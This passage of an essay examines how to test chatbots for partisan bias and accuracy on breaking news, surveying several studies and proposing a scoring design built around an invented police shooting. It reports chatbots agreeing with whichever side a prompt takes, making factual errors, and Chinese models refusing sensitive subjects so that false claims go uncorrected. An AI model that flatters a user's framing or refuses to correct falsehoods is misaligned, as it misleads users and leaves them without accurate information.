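Liberals and conservatives approved of Grok's default answers as evenly as they did the balanced ones, but both groups liked Grok's less, so they rarely reached the frontier. Each side's approval of the balanced answers was only about 0.06 lower than its approval of answers that took its side. The drop was larger on some issues, at 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving police funding to social services. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying "there are not two sides of this coin".

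These results are good evidence that people who disagree about a policy can approve of the same answer. They are weaker evidence about which model is best at writing balanced answers, because only GPT wrote them and it followed a fixed format. Some participants may have liked the short paragraphs rather than the balance.

Stray and colleagues deliberately limited the study to values. They would ask whether someone favours carbon taxes, for example, but not whether the climate is changing.

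### A false answer that pleases both sides

If someone used maximum equal approval to choose an answer about the pistol, the result could be false. Suppose a chatbot has four possible answers on the first evening, with these invented approval scores:

| Answer | Department's supporters | Mayor's supporters |
|---|---|---|
| "It was a pistol." | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| "It was a phone." | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| "Neither video shows what it was." | 0.6 | 0.6 |
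| "It was a replica gun." | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The answer that the man had a replica weapon scores highest, because the department's supporters can still say that the officer had good reason to be afraid, and the mayor's supporters can still say that the man was unarmed. The formula has no term for evidence, so this answer gets the top score even though nobody has any evidence for it.

The problem remains after the photograph comes out and shows a pistol. If the mayor's supporters still dislike hearing that, "It was a pistol" might score 0.9 from one side and 0.4 from the other, while "Accounts still differ" scores 0.6 from both. The formula would then pick the second answer, which is false balance because nobody believes in the replica any longer.

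Stray and colleagues anticipate the objection that people can approve of an answer that isn't true. They expect people to reject misleading arguments from the other side, which would make approved answers more accurate, but they leave testing this to future research. It seems plausible when one side knows that a statement is false and can explain why, but neither side can do that for the replica at ten on the first evening.

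They also suspect that most factual disputes are really about which sources to trust and how to interpret the facts. Much of the argument between the department and the mayor is about those things, but whom people trust doesn't change what is in the evidence bag.

Asking raters about accuracy instead of approval probably wouldn't solve the problem, because people who like an answer tend to consider it accurate too. In the study, ratings of approval, fairness, bias and trust were closely related, and the researchers cite earlier work on news in which perceived accuracy followed the same pattern.

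The researchers reject the idea that a neutral chatbot should never change anyone's political views. That definition of neutrality would be worse for facts, because the chatbot would have to hide the information most likely to change a user's mind, such as the photograph.

### The Washington Post's count of arguments

In mid-2026 the Washington Post asked six models political questions and sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time and gave only left-leaning arguments in the other 7%. The left-only share was 80% for GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Gab's Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3.

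According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, the Post tested the chatbots through the companies' programming interfaces and limited answers to 30 words, which leaves about 15 words for each side. One-sided answers became much rarer in the rerun without the limit, which suggests that the Post's figures exaggerate how one-sided ordinary answers are. But the limit applied to all the chatbots, so it can't explain why Gemini did so much better than the others.

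Counting sides also gives a model a higher score for presenting a second side, however weak. Asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy. The Decoder points out that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. In breaking news, the same scoring would favour an answer that still included the claim "it was a phone" long after the photograph had shown a pistol.

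### Forum AI's test of news answers

Forum AI's NewsBench, from May 2026, is more relevant to breaking news because it covers accuracy as well as neutrality. Forum AI gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok 3,136 prompts on subjects from foreign affairs to consumer questions. AI judges checked each answer for factual errors, partisan lean and poor sources.

Forum AI adjusted the judges until they agreed with a bipartisan group of experts 86% of the time. They still disagreed on about one answer in seven, which is a substantial error rate when slightly less than a quarter of all answers failed on neutrality. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* explains that the judges learn from the experts' reasoning as well as their ratings, but capture only "the central tendency of expert judgment". On a contested claim, the experts may have no settled view for the judges to learn.

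| Chatbot | Answers with a factual error | Direction of neutrality failures, all questions | Direction of neutrality failures, election questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9% | Left 16 times as often as right | 92% left |
| Gemini | 25% | Left 5 times as often as right | 90% left |
| Claude | 41% | Left 13 times as often as right | 100% left |
| Grok | 43% | Right 4 times as often as left | 76% right |

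Forum AI's 90% failure rate for election answers includes answers that failed for errors, political lean or their sources. The Star reports that nearly 36% contained errors, so at least 54% must have failed only for their lean or sources.

The 90% figure is surprisingly high, because across all subjects just under a quarter of answers failed on neutrality and about 15% cited a state-controlled foreign outlet, so at most 40% had either problem. Either these problems were far more common on election questions, or the 90% also includes other sourcing faults. Forum AI's announcement doesn't make clear which.

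Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that 44% of answers to breaking-news prompts contained an error, compared with 26% for "evergreen" prompts, whose subjects don't depend on the day's news. Error rates also varied by subject, from 27% on the economy, prices and tariffs to 45% on Iran and war powers, so differences in the mix of subjects may explain part of the gap between the two kinds of prompt.

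Forum AI also tested a matched pair of prompts, much like Anthropic's. One stated that voter ID laws protect democracy, and the other stated that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it received, and Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini engaged with both statements without endorsing either.

The judges recorded errors and lean separately, so the results don't show which side the errors helped. Claude attributed two quotations about Democrats' use of social media to Raúl Grijalva, a congressman who had died months earlier, instead of Adelita Grijalva. That error doesn't obviously help either party. Grok stated that Iran had no effective navy or air force left, although public reports described its forces as only degraded. That error probably helps people who defend American military action, but both count only as factual errors.

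Anthropic wants to review the underlying data, according to the Star. The two companies' results for Claude are compatible, because a model can help both sides equally when a user asks for an argument and still lean left when a user asks about the news.

Grok's results vary even more between tests. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's raters placed xAI's models second furthest to the left in 2025. In Stray and colleagues' study, the two sides approved of Grok almost equally. In the Post's test, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still leaned left overall. In Forum AI's test, it leaned right. xAI released several versions of Grok over this period, which probably explains some of the variation. The tests also differ so much in their questions and scoring that the same version could plausibly get different results on each.

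### New facts and partisan direction

A test of partisan bias in factual verdicts on breaking news has to include contested claims about new events and record which side each wrong answer helps. Few tests meet even the second requirement. Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026) describes one that does, a study by the research group Just Facts. The group gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude 100 multiple-choice questions designed to draw out falsehoods from the left and from the right. One is about the share of American households with children in which a child goes hungry on an average day because of poverty.

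This design directly measures which side factual errors favor, though the result depends on who chooses the questions and whether the falsehoods on each side are equally tempting. The questions also need known answers, which a contested claim doesn't have until it is resolved.

The table compares this study with the other neutrality tests and with the main tests of news accuracy.

| Test | Contested new facts | Partisan direction |
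|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Paired Prompts | No | Compares help for each side, but not errors |
| OpenAI's five axes | No, and excludes web search | Compares liberal and conservative questions, but not errors |
| Center for AI Safety's covert-bias test | No | Compares rhetoric and help on matched topics |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | No | Records perceived slant |
| Stray and colleagues | No, values only | Records approval from each side |
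| Washington Post | No | Counts left-leaning and right-leaning arguments |
| Just Facts | No, known answers only | Yes, for factual errors |
| Stanford team's BBC questions | New facts, but with published answers | No |
| NewsGuard's monitor | Recent claims already known to be false | No |
| Fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity on X | Some | Records the party of the post's author, not the side the claim helps |
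| Forum AI's NewsBench | Breaking news, but scored for verifiable errors | Records the lean of answers, not of errors |

No published test appears to cover both columns fully. The study of requests on X and NewsBench come closest.

NewsBench has the more useful data, because it includes breaking news and a separate accuracy score for every answer. About 30% of its 12,542 answers, or roughly 3,800, contained a factual error. Forum AI could sort those errors by the side they help and report the breaking-news ones separately. That would show whether each chatbot's mistakes favour one party, although claims that were still unresolved when the judges scored them would need rescoring later.

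## How a test could separate factual judgement from partisanship

One answer about the pistol can't show whether a chatbot weighed the evidence fairly or took a side, even after the photograph comes out. Answers to several hundred claims can, because a fair chatbot's unlucky mistakes should hurt both parties, while a partisan chatbot's mistakes will keep helping the same one.

### A test that waits for the answer

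Testers could ask chatbots about contested claims while the news is fresh, keep the answers, and score them after the claims are resolved. Most of these methods come from published studies, but no study appears to combine them, so the design as a whole is a proposal.

| Step | Published method | New in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Collect claims within hours of an event | Same-day news questions; headlines balanced by party | Balancing claims that are still in dispute |
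| Write down what would settle each claim | Forecasting contests | Using such rules for chatbots' political verdicts |
| Save the evidence then available | Fact-checking tests with a fixed set of pages | A dated set of pages for a breaking story |
| Record the verdict and the confidence | Separate scores for each | Keeping the ordinary chat answer as well |
| Wait for the resolution | Forecasting contests | Comparing how many claims resolve on each side |
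| Score each side separately | Studies of how people judge headlines | Doing the same for chatbots and new events |

Testers have to split each account into single claims before scoring it. The footage of Renee Good's death supported part of the government's account and undermined the rest, so "the car moved towards the agent" and "the car hit the agent" should be separate entries. People from both parties should then agree on which side each claim would help, before anyone knows whether it is true. They should ignore who posted the claim.

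The test should also include events under officials of each party. In the invented shooting, the claim that helps the right is also the official one. A chatbot that accepted every official account would look right-wing on that event, but left-wing on a shooting by city police whose Democratic mayor defended them. If every event involved a Republican federal government, the test couldn't separate trust in officials from a partisan lean.

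Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, give a reason to save the pages. They had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, write passages that supported, refuted or discussed each of 500 claims, then used those passages to search for evidence. About half of the documents found differed between versions, although the system's final verdicts stayed fairly stable. A chatbot's initial hunch may therefore change which pages it reads. Giving every chatbot the same saved pages tests its judgement, and a second run with live search tests the whole product.

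The chatbot should first answer the question as a user would ask it, then give a probability that the claim is false. The ordinary answer matters because a chatbot might write "unclear" about weak claims that help one party and "false" about equally weak claims that help the other. The probability makes scoring possible. When AlDahoul and Zaki tested seven commercial models in October 2026, six returned no internal probabilities, so the researchers asked for a rating from 0 to 100 instead.

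The claim about the pistol could be resolved as true if photographs or laboratory reports on the object show a firearm, false if they show something else, and unresolved if neither is public after six months. A press release from the department or the mayor would not count. These details would have mattered in the shooting of Julio Sosa-Celis. A rule that accepted agents' sworn testimony would have given the wrong answer for a month, and a thirty-day deadline would have passed about eight weeks before the surveillance footage became public.

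### Why the number of rejected claims misleads

Once it is known which claims were true, an obvious way to score the chatbot is to count how many of each side's claims it called false. Suppose a test has 100 claims that would help the right, 60 of them false, and 100 that would help the left, 40 of them false. The chatbot calls 90% of the false claims and 5% of the true claims false, whichever side they help.

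| | Claims that help the right | Claims that help the left |
|---|---|---|
| False claims in the test | 60 | 40 |
| True claims in the test | 40 | 60 |
| False claims the model rejects (90%) | 54 | 36 |
| True claims the model rejects (5%) | 2 | 3 |
| **Total rejected** | **56** | **39** |

The model applies the same standard to both sides and rejects 17 more claims on the right only because there are more false claims on that side.

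If the model became harsher only towards the right, rejecting 95% of false claims and 10% of true ones that help that side, it would reject 57 + 4 = 61 of the right's claims. That is just five more than before, even though the model would reject twice as many of the true ones. If it became harsher only towards the left instead, it would reject 38 + 6 = 44 of the left's claims. The gap between the sides would shrink from 17 to 12, so a bias against the left would make the model look fairer.

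Real claims are unlikely to divide evenly either. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues examined a similar problem on Twitter in a 2024 *Nature* paper. According to MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024), they sampled 9,000 users who had posted about the 2020 election, half with a pro-Trump hashtag and half with a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. But the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites, whether professional fact-checkers or politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites.

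The researchers conclude that unequal suspensions aren't evidence of bias, though they don't rule bias out. The study rated whole websites rather than single claims, and the users it studied don't represent Americans in general. The same reasoning still applies to chatbots. Grok's unequal verdicts on Republicans' and Democrats' posts, for example, don't by themselves show political bias. The imbalance can also be much larger than 60 to 40. *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* cites a finding that over 90% of articles from "fake news" sites before the 2016 election were pro-Trump.

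### Sensitivity and threshold

Psychologists separate skill from bias with signal detection theory, which they borrowed from work on radar. It gives a judge two scores. Sensitivity is how well the judge tells true claims from false ones, and the threshold is how much evidence the judge requires before calling a claim false:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here d′ is sensitivity and c is the threshold. H is the share of false claims the model calls false, and F is the share of true claims it calls false. The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.282 and z(5%) is about −1.645. A model that guesses has a d′ of zero. A higher c means it takes more evidence for the model to call a claim false.

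| Standard the model applies | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | +0.18 |
| Harsher | 95% | 10% | 2.93 | −0.18 |

The harsher model tells true claims from false ones exactly as well as before, but it now needs less evidence to call a claim from the right false. This change is clear in c but barely affects the count.

Partisanship in people mostly takes this form. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) asked 274 Democrats and Republicans whether 80 political headlines were true. Half of the headlines were true, and half favoured Democrats while the other half favoured Republicans. The study scores acceptance rather than rejection, so a "hit" is a true headline that a participant calls true. Participants' average sensitivity was only 0.52. Their threshold for accepting a headline was on average 0.66 lower when it suited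 their own party, compared with a gap of 0.36 between the two sides in the invented model.

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, found the same pattern in 256,337 judgements from 31 experiments. People were more inclined to call headlines true when the headlines suited their politics, but they weren't clearly better or worse at telling which of those headlines were true, a skill known as discernment. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, another meta-analysis, also found no significant effect on discernment. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* tested politicians' statements and found that agreeing with a statement's politics had an effect of about 0.66 on belief and only about 0.08 on discernment. None of these studies tested chatbots, but chatbots learn from human writing, so it makes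 sense to check whether their threshold for calling a claim true varies with the claim's politics.

Sensitivity could also differ between the sides. If a chatbot's searches find better reporting on one party's claims, it will probably judge those claims more accurately. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* measures this difference in people with a separate index that compares sensitivity on congenial and uncongenial claims. A test of chatbots should report d′ and c for each side.

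Reliable estimates require many claims. With the 200 in the example, the estimated gap in c has a standard error of about 0.27, so a real gap of 0.36 could easily be mistaken for chance. A test would need nearly 900 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if many claims came from the same few events, because their outcomes tend to be linked. Very accurate models also cause a problem because z is infinite if a model rejects every false claim in a group. Hubeny and colleagues handle such cases by assuming half an error, so 20 out of 20 counts as 97.5%.

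### When unequal thresholds are accurate

Unequal thresholds show that a model treats the two sides differently, but it may have a good reason. If 60% of the claims that help the right are false, a judge who knows this should be readier to call the next one false. In the standard version of signal detection theory, the threshold that produces the most correct verdicts is:

best c = −ln(number of false claims / number of true claims) / d′

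In the example, this gives thresholds of −0.14 for the right and +0.14 for the left. The model that became harsher towards the right had thresholds of −0.18 and +0.18, which look biased but are close to the most accurate ones. They raise the number of correct verdicts on the right from 92 to 93.

This doesn't make the policy fair. A user who asks about the pistol wants to know about this man and this officer. The harsher model wrongly rejects four true claims from the right, instead of two, because other claims from that side were false. The 60% figure also depends on which claims the testers happened to collect, and a chatbot can't know the rate for tonight's news.

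Testers can remove this excuse. After the resolution, they can pick equal numbers of true and false claims on each side, tell the model that half of each side's claims are false, and give it the saved pages. This works only with a model whose training ended before the events. If c still differs between the sides, a difference in the number of false claims can't justify it. However, the equal split makes the test less realistic. Sultan and colleagues point out that almost all headline experiments use equal numbers of true and false items, unlike the news that people see online.

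### Confidence on each side

A verdict of "false" counts the same in these formulas whether the model was 51% or 99% sure. The Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s, takes confidence into account:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the model's stated probability that a claim is false, and o is 1 if the claim proves false and 0 if it proves true. Lower scores are better. A chatbot that gives the pistol claim a 50% chance of being false scores 0.25 whatever the photograph shows. One that says 95% scores 0.0025 if the object was a phone and 0.9025 if it was a pistol. If the evidence really supported 50%, the 95% answer would average about 0.45. Over many claims, a chatbot therefore scores best by stating the probability that the evidence supports, so a careful answer on the first evening can earn credit later.

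However, the two sides' raw Brier scores aren't directly comparable. Suppose a model rates 50 claims on each side as 80% likely to be false, and 30 of those on the right and 40 of those on the left turn out to be false.

| | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability of being false | 80% | 80% |
| Share that proved false | 60% | 80% |
| Penalty for poor calibration | (0.80 − 0.60)² = 0.04 | 0 |
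| Penalty for unpredictable outcomes | 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 | 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 |
| **Brier score** | **0.28** | **0.16** |

Only 0.04 of the 0.12 gap comes from poor calibration. The rest arises because a 60–40 split is harder to predict than an 80–20 one. The calibration error is the more useful result because it shows which side the model's errors favour. This model overstates by 20 points the chance that claims helping the right are false, but makes no such error for claims helping the left.

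Calibration and equal thresholds can conflict. When one side makes more false claims, an imperfect model that is well calibrated for both sides will generally have different error rates for each. Testers should therefore say in advance which standard they consider fair. Calibration suits a chatbot that gives probabilities, because it lets the model use what is known about each side's record. Equal thresholds suit a chatbot that gives verdicts without probabilities, because people whose true claims are rejected can't see how likely the model thought those claims were.

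### The same evidence with the parties swapped

A party-swap test can give a result the same day, without waiting months for the facts to be resolved, because it compares a model's verdicts with each other instead of with the truth. Testers write one file of evidence and change only the parties of the people in it. In one version of the invented shooting, the federal government is Republican and the mayor is a Democrat, and in the other the parties are reversed. The videos and statements stay the same, so any change in the verdict beyond random variation between answers must depend on party.

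Psychologists have long tested people this way. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty rated the methods of the same invented studies more highly when the results supported their view. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments of this kind, with more than 18,000 participants, and found almost the same amount of bias in liberals (an average correlation of 0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

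The closest method for fact-checking models swaps sources' trust labels rather than party labels. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave models 1,584 claims with fixed evidence from sources carrying labels such as "high" or "low" trust, then swapped the high and low labels. They held that the verdict should follow the evidence, and that the labels should affect only the model's confidence and whether it requests more searching.

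Confidence and searching changed as intended in 49 of 50 comparisons. But the swap also changed between 4% and 23% of confident verdicts from Qwen3 models, and up to 50% from another team's fact-checking model. One example was the claim that people at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis had not practised social distancing. Changing one Facebook post from low to high trust turned the verdict from "supported" to "refuted", with 95% confidence both times. In 14 of 15 comparisons, more verdicts changed when the prompt stated the rule, though that prompt also encouraged models to hold back when they had only low-trust sources.

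A party-swap test could use the same three scores. It should also include a version with no party labels, because a difference in results between two labels doesn't show which label caused it. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) included this control when it tested how models classified 200 political statements as positive, negative or neutral under four Austrian party labels. The paper adapted an earlier experiment on people, in which the Greens' label made ratings more positive, the far-right FPÖ's label made them more negative, and the labels of two centrist parties had no effect.

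A swap can also make very little difference, as in AlDahoul and Zaki's test of seven commercial models. When they changed only the job of the person posting a claim, none of the models doubted people with lower-status jobs more. All seven were more doubtful when the person had two earlier posts that fact-checkers had rated false. The models could evidently use a relevant detail and mostly ignore an irrelevant one. The test doesn't show whether they would ignore party on a claim like the one about the pistol, because the researchers tried party labels only on open models and non-political claims.

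If testers swapped the parties in a real event, such as the Renee Good case, the story would contradict everything a model could find about it. Invented events avoid this problem, but they lack the many half-reliable reports that make breaking news hard to judge. Comparing different real claims about different parties isn't a substitute for swapping them. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a GPT model rejected false claims connected to Germany's far-right AfD more readily than those connected to other parties, even on subjects it knew little about. The model may have a lower threshold for rejecting claims about the AfD, but measuring that would also require true claims about the party, because rejecting false ones is correct.

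The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost raised a deeper objection to the research on partisan bias in people, arguing that it is rational to judge new information in the light of earlier beliefs. By that reasoning, if one party's officials had lied about shootings more often, a chatbot should trust their next announcement less, and swapping the parties should change its verdict. Ditto (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, replies that Bayes' rule lets earlier beliefs affect the conclusion but not determine how strong the new evidence is, since someone who dismissed every unwelcome study as badly made could never learn from one.

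This suggests asking a chatbot both how likely it is that the man had a pistol and how strongly the video suggests that he did. The president's party might reasonably affect the first answer but not the second, because a parked van hides the man's hand in either case. The distinction is weaker for the department's announcement, since a speaker's record affects how strong a statement is as evidence. A party swap is therefore most convincing with footage, documents and measurements. If a chatbot read the same video differently after a swap and also had unequal thresholds on resolved claims, partisanship would be by far the most likely explanation.

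### Who decides what was true

Scoring by resolution requires somebody to set the correct answers, and anyone who distrusts that person will distrust the score. Researchers often use the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) took its correct answers from PolitiFact's archive of about 25,000 fact-checks. If PolitiFact leaned to one side, a chatbot with the same lean would look accurate.

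In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued that fact-checkers pick statements without a clear system, split or merge them at will, and rule on causes and predictions that nobody can verify. The communication researcher Michelle Amazeen replied in 2015 that these faults didn't justify condemning the whole practice, and that leading fact-checkers were largely consistent when they examined the same claims.

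Later comparisons give each side some support. In 2018 Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker. The two fact-checkers rarely checked the same statement, and when they did, they agreed well on obvious truths and falsehoods but much less on statements near the middle of their rating scales. In 2023 Sian Lee and colleagues compared PolitiFact with Snopes and found one conflicting verdict among 749 matching claims, after allowing for small differences in ratings. Yet fact-checkers agreed far less often on the posts that X users had sent to Grok and Perplexity, probably because fact-checking organisations choose claims they can settle, while users ask about anything.

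AlDahoul and Zaki used only claims that PolitiFact had rated at either end of its scale, which avoids the ratings on which fact-checkers disagree most. But this also removes half-true claims, where partisanship can most influence a verdict. Even perfect agreement between fact-checkers wouldn't rule out a partisan lean they share.

The objection about how fact-checkers pick statements is weaker than it might seem. If they check more false claims from one party, a simple count will be misleading, but d′ and c won't be, as long as the claims they check are about as hard to judge as the ones they skip.

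Critics can also write their own answer key, as Just Facts did for its audit of four chatbots. Issues & Insights gives the correct answer to the question about child hunger as less than 1%. The US Department of Agriculture's figure is 0.19% of households with children, and all four chatbots chose the right option. But the result depends on the question's wording, which specifies hunger because of poverty on an average day. The department also measures food insecurity, and well over 10% of households with children had trouble getting enough food at some point in the year. An auditor on the left could write an equally accurate question about food insecurity, for which "less than 1%" would be a tempting but false answer.

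Rival audits are most useful when the auditors publish every question, so that opponents can check the answers. It would be better for critics from each side to write half the questions, and for both sides to agree on the answers before anyone tests a chatbot.

Another reply to the objection is to use panels drawn from both parties. In Mosleh and colleagues' study, politically balanced groups of ordinary people led to the same conclusion about low-quality news as professional fact-checkers did. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) also found that non-experts' judgements of truth often match experts'. But when Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick (2022) asked a politically balanced panel what platforms should do about 368 news articles, the panel lacked consensus on many of them. It wasn't asked whether the articles were true. Panel members from the two parties may also differ in skill. Sultan and colleagues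 found that Democrats were on average better than Republicans at telling true headlines from false ones, though the headlines weren't representative of all news.

A panel has an easier job if it only has to apply a rule that the testers wrote in advance. "Does this photograph show a firearm?" should divide people less than "Did the department tell the truth?" Publishing the rule before the evidence comes out also stops either side from changing the standard once it knows the answer. The panel still depends on institutions to photograph the object and run the laboratory tests. If half the country distrusts the laboratory, it will reject the test's answer too. Testers can reduce this problem by requiring evidence from two bodies that don't answer to the same party, but then they will be able to settle fewer claims.

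### Claims that never resolve

Testers have to leave unresolved claims out of the score because those claims have no known correct answer. This can skew the score if a claim's truth affects whether it gets resolved, which may happen because governments control much of the evidence.

Suppose a department makes 50 claims, of which 25 are true. It releases evidence that settles 20 of the true claims, but evidence from elsewhere settles only five of the false ones. A chatbot that believed every claim would be correct on 80% of the 25 settled claims, but on only half of all 50. The sensitivity and threshold scores would reveal this problem, because the chatbot would call none of the false claims false, however many were settled. These scores would work less well if the settled false claims were unusually easy to spot.

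Data from X show how much this step can change a result. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) studied 218,382 proposed Community Notes. Contributors had written 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts as on Democrats'. Among the 9% of notes that were approved, the ratio was 2.3.

The researchers have good reason to prefer the second figure, because many proposed notes only express political disagreement. For example, contributors proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and only 13 were approved. But the 91% of all proposed notes that were not approved include an unknown number that correctly disputed false posts. If correct notes were rejected more often on one party's posts, the ratio of 2.3 would be too high or too low.

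Testers can't eliminate this uncertainty, but they can show how large it is. They should publish the share of claims that resolved on each side, then score the unresolved ones twice, first as if the chatbot had got them all wrong and then as if it had got them all right. In the example of the department's 50 claims, the chatbot's accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, so the 80% figure is unreliable. Testers can also compare claims that resolved within a week with those that took months. If a chatbot does worse on the slow ones, it probably does even worse on claims that never resolve.

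## What a chatbot can say while the facts are disputed

Scoring answers after the photograph comes out doesn't help the user who asks "Was he armed?" at ten on the evening of the invented shooting. The chatbot has to reply from what is public by then, and it has roughly five options:

1. **Refuse.** "I can't help with questions about this incident."
2. **Put both accounts side by side.** "The department says he pointed a pistol. The mayor says it was a phone."
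3. **Attribute each account and give its basis.** "The officer's own department says he pointed a pistol but has released no photograph of one. The mayor, who belongs to the opposing party, says it was a phone and has released no evidence either."
4. **Grade its confidence and date the answer.** "As of 10 p.m., a pistol and a phone look about equally likely. A photograph of the object would settle it."
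5. **Give a flat verdict.** "Yes, he had a pistol."

The refusal can't be wrong about the object, but it leaves out things the chatbot knows, such as what the videos show. The side-by-side answer is accurate and short, but it gives readers no reason to believe either account and no way to tell when it has gone out of date.

An answer that attributes each claim to its source lets the reader see that neither side has produced evidence and that both have an interest in the outcome. But this works only if both sides have spoken. If the department makes its announcement an hour before the mayor does, an attributed answer during that hour will include only the department's claim about the pistol.

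The graded answer addresses the question directly, and its time stamp lets later readers see that it may be out of date. However, the chatbot may judge the odds poorly. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how language models express uncertainty, warns that they are often overconfident even when their accuracy is questionable.

The user asked for a flat verdict, and once the photograph is out, that is the best of the five responses. At ten, when the odds are about even, a flat verdict would be wrong about half the time, and the user couldn't tell when it was wrong.

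### Ruling on part of a claim

Most political posts contain several claims, and a chatbot can treat them differently. Suppose one user pastes in a post attacking the officer and another pastes in one defending him.

| Part of the claim | Post attacking the officer | Post defending the officer | Reply at ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | "The video shows a phone" | "The video shows a pistol" | False in both cases, because neither video shows what the object was |
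| Attributed | "The mayor says it was a phone" | "The department says it was a pistol" | True in both cases |
| Inferred | "He was unarmed" | "He was armed" | Not yet known; a photograph or laboratory report would settle it |
| Evaluative | "The officer had no right to shoot" | "The officer was right to shoot" | No verdict, but an explanation of the rules on deadly force and the facts they depend on |

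The videos don't show a pistol, so a chatbot can flatly reject the claim that they do, even if it can't determine whether there was one. This is useful because people often cite a video as proof of more than it shows.

The order of the reply matters, however. If the chatbot answers the post defending the officer with "False", and only then explains that it means the video, many readers will conclude that there was no pistol. It is safer to start with the open question:

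> As of 10 p.m., nobody has published anything that shows what he was holding. Two bystander videos show him raising a dark object, but not what it was. The department says it was a pistol and the mayor says it was a phone, but neither has released evidence.

This response combines the attributed answer with the time stamp and leaves out the odds. Its four sentences may annoy someone who wanted a yes or no, but each will still be true of that evening whatever the photograph turns out to show.

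### When caution misleads

Refusing to answer can favour one side. NewsGuard's *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reported that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims favourable to China 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. This was mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. These refusals helped the government even when the chatbots didn't repeat the false claims, because users who had already seen the claims got no correction.

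Users are also less satisfied with refusals than with false answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate 18 answers each to general questions. Half of the definite answers were correct and half were invented, and some participants also received two or four refusals. On a five-point satisfaction scale, refusals without a reason averaged about 1.2. Participants were more satisfied with the invented answers, although they recognised them as less accurate than the correct ones. Giving a reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with refusals to 1.9 when participants received two, but made no clear difference when they received four.

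Nahar and colleagues found no sign that a chatbot gains credibility for its other answers by sometimes refusing. Their result also suggests a problem for developers who train models on users' ratings, because users could rate a guess about the pistol above an honest "I don't know". The researchers left out political questions, so this preference may be weaker or stronger when the subject is a disputed shooting.

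The side-by-side answer has a longer history of criticism, most of it about news coverage of climate change. The best-known study, *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), sampled 636 articles published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that dealt with whether humans contribute to global warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that they do and the view that natural variation alone explains it. Another 35% presented both views but stressed the human contribution, which was closest to the scientific consensus. Journalists had misinformed their readers about the state of the evidence by following a norm of fairness.

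Their paper also measured coverage of what governments should do, and treated coverage that balanced mandatory against voluntary action as departing from the scientific consensus. The blog Inkstain (2008) accepted that false balance was a real problem, but objected that the paper had confused what the science shows with what ought to be done. The objection is fair, because scientists can establish that emissions warm the planet, but whether to limit them by law also depends on what people value. Giving several views on that question isn't false balance. A chatbot likewise needs to separate the question of what the man was holding from the question of whether the officer had the right to shoot.

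The 2004 figures are also out of date. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) examined newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 relevant articles, 90% represented the human role accurately, 150 (about 6%) gave false balance and 113 (about 4%) denied the human role or played it down. The samples aren't directly comparable, since the later one included letters and editorials. But McAllister and colleagues point out that other researchers still often cite the older paper as evidence of a current problem.

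Showing both sides does less damage if the writer also says how much evidence supports each. Northwestern University (2022) describes experiments by Imundo and Rapp in which readers gave less weight to people who deny climate change when an article quoting both sides also stressed the expert consensus. Pingree, Brossard and McLeod (2014), in *Effects of journalistic adjudication on factual beliefs, news evaluations, information seeking*, compared "he said/she said" reports of political disputes with reports that said who was right. Reports that said who was right corrected readers' beliefs and improved their opinion of the news, but they made readers with little interest in the dispute less confident that they could find the truth in politics.

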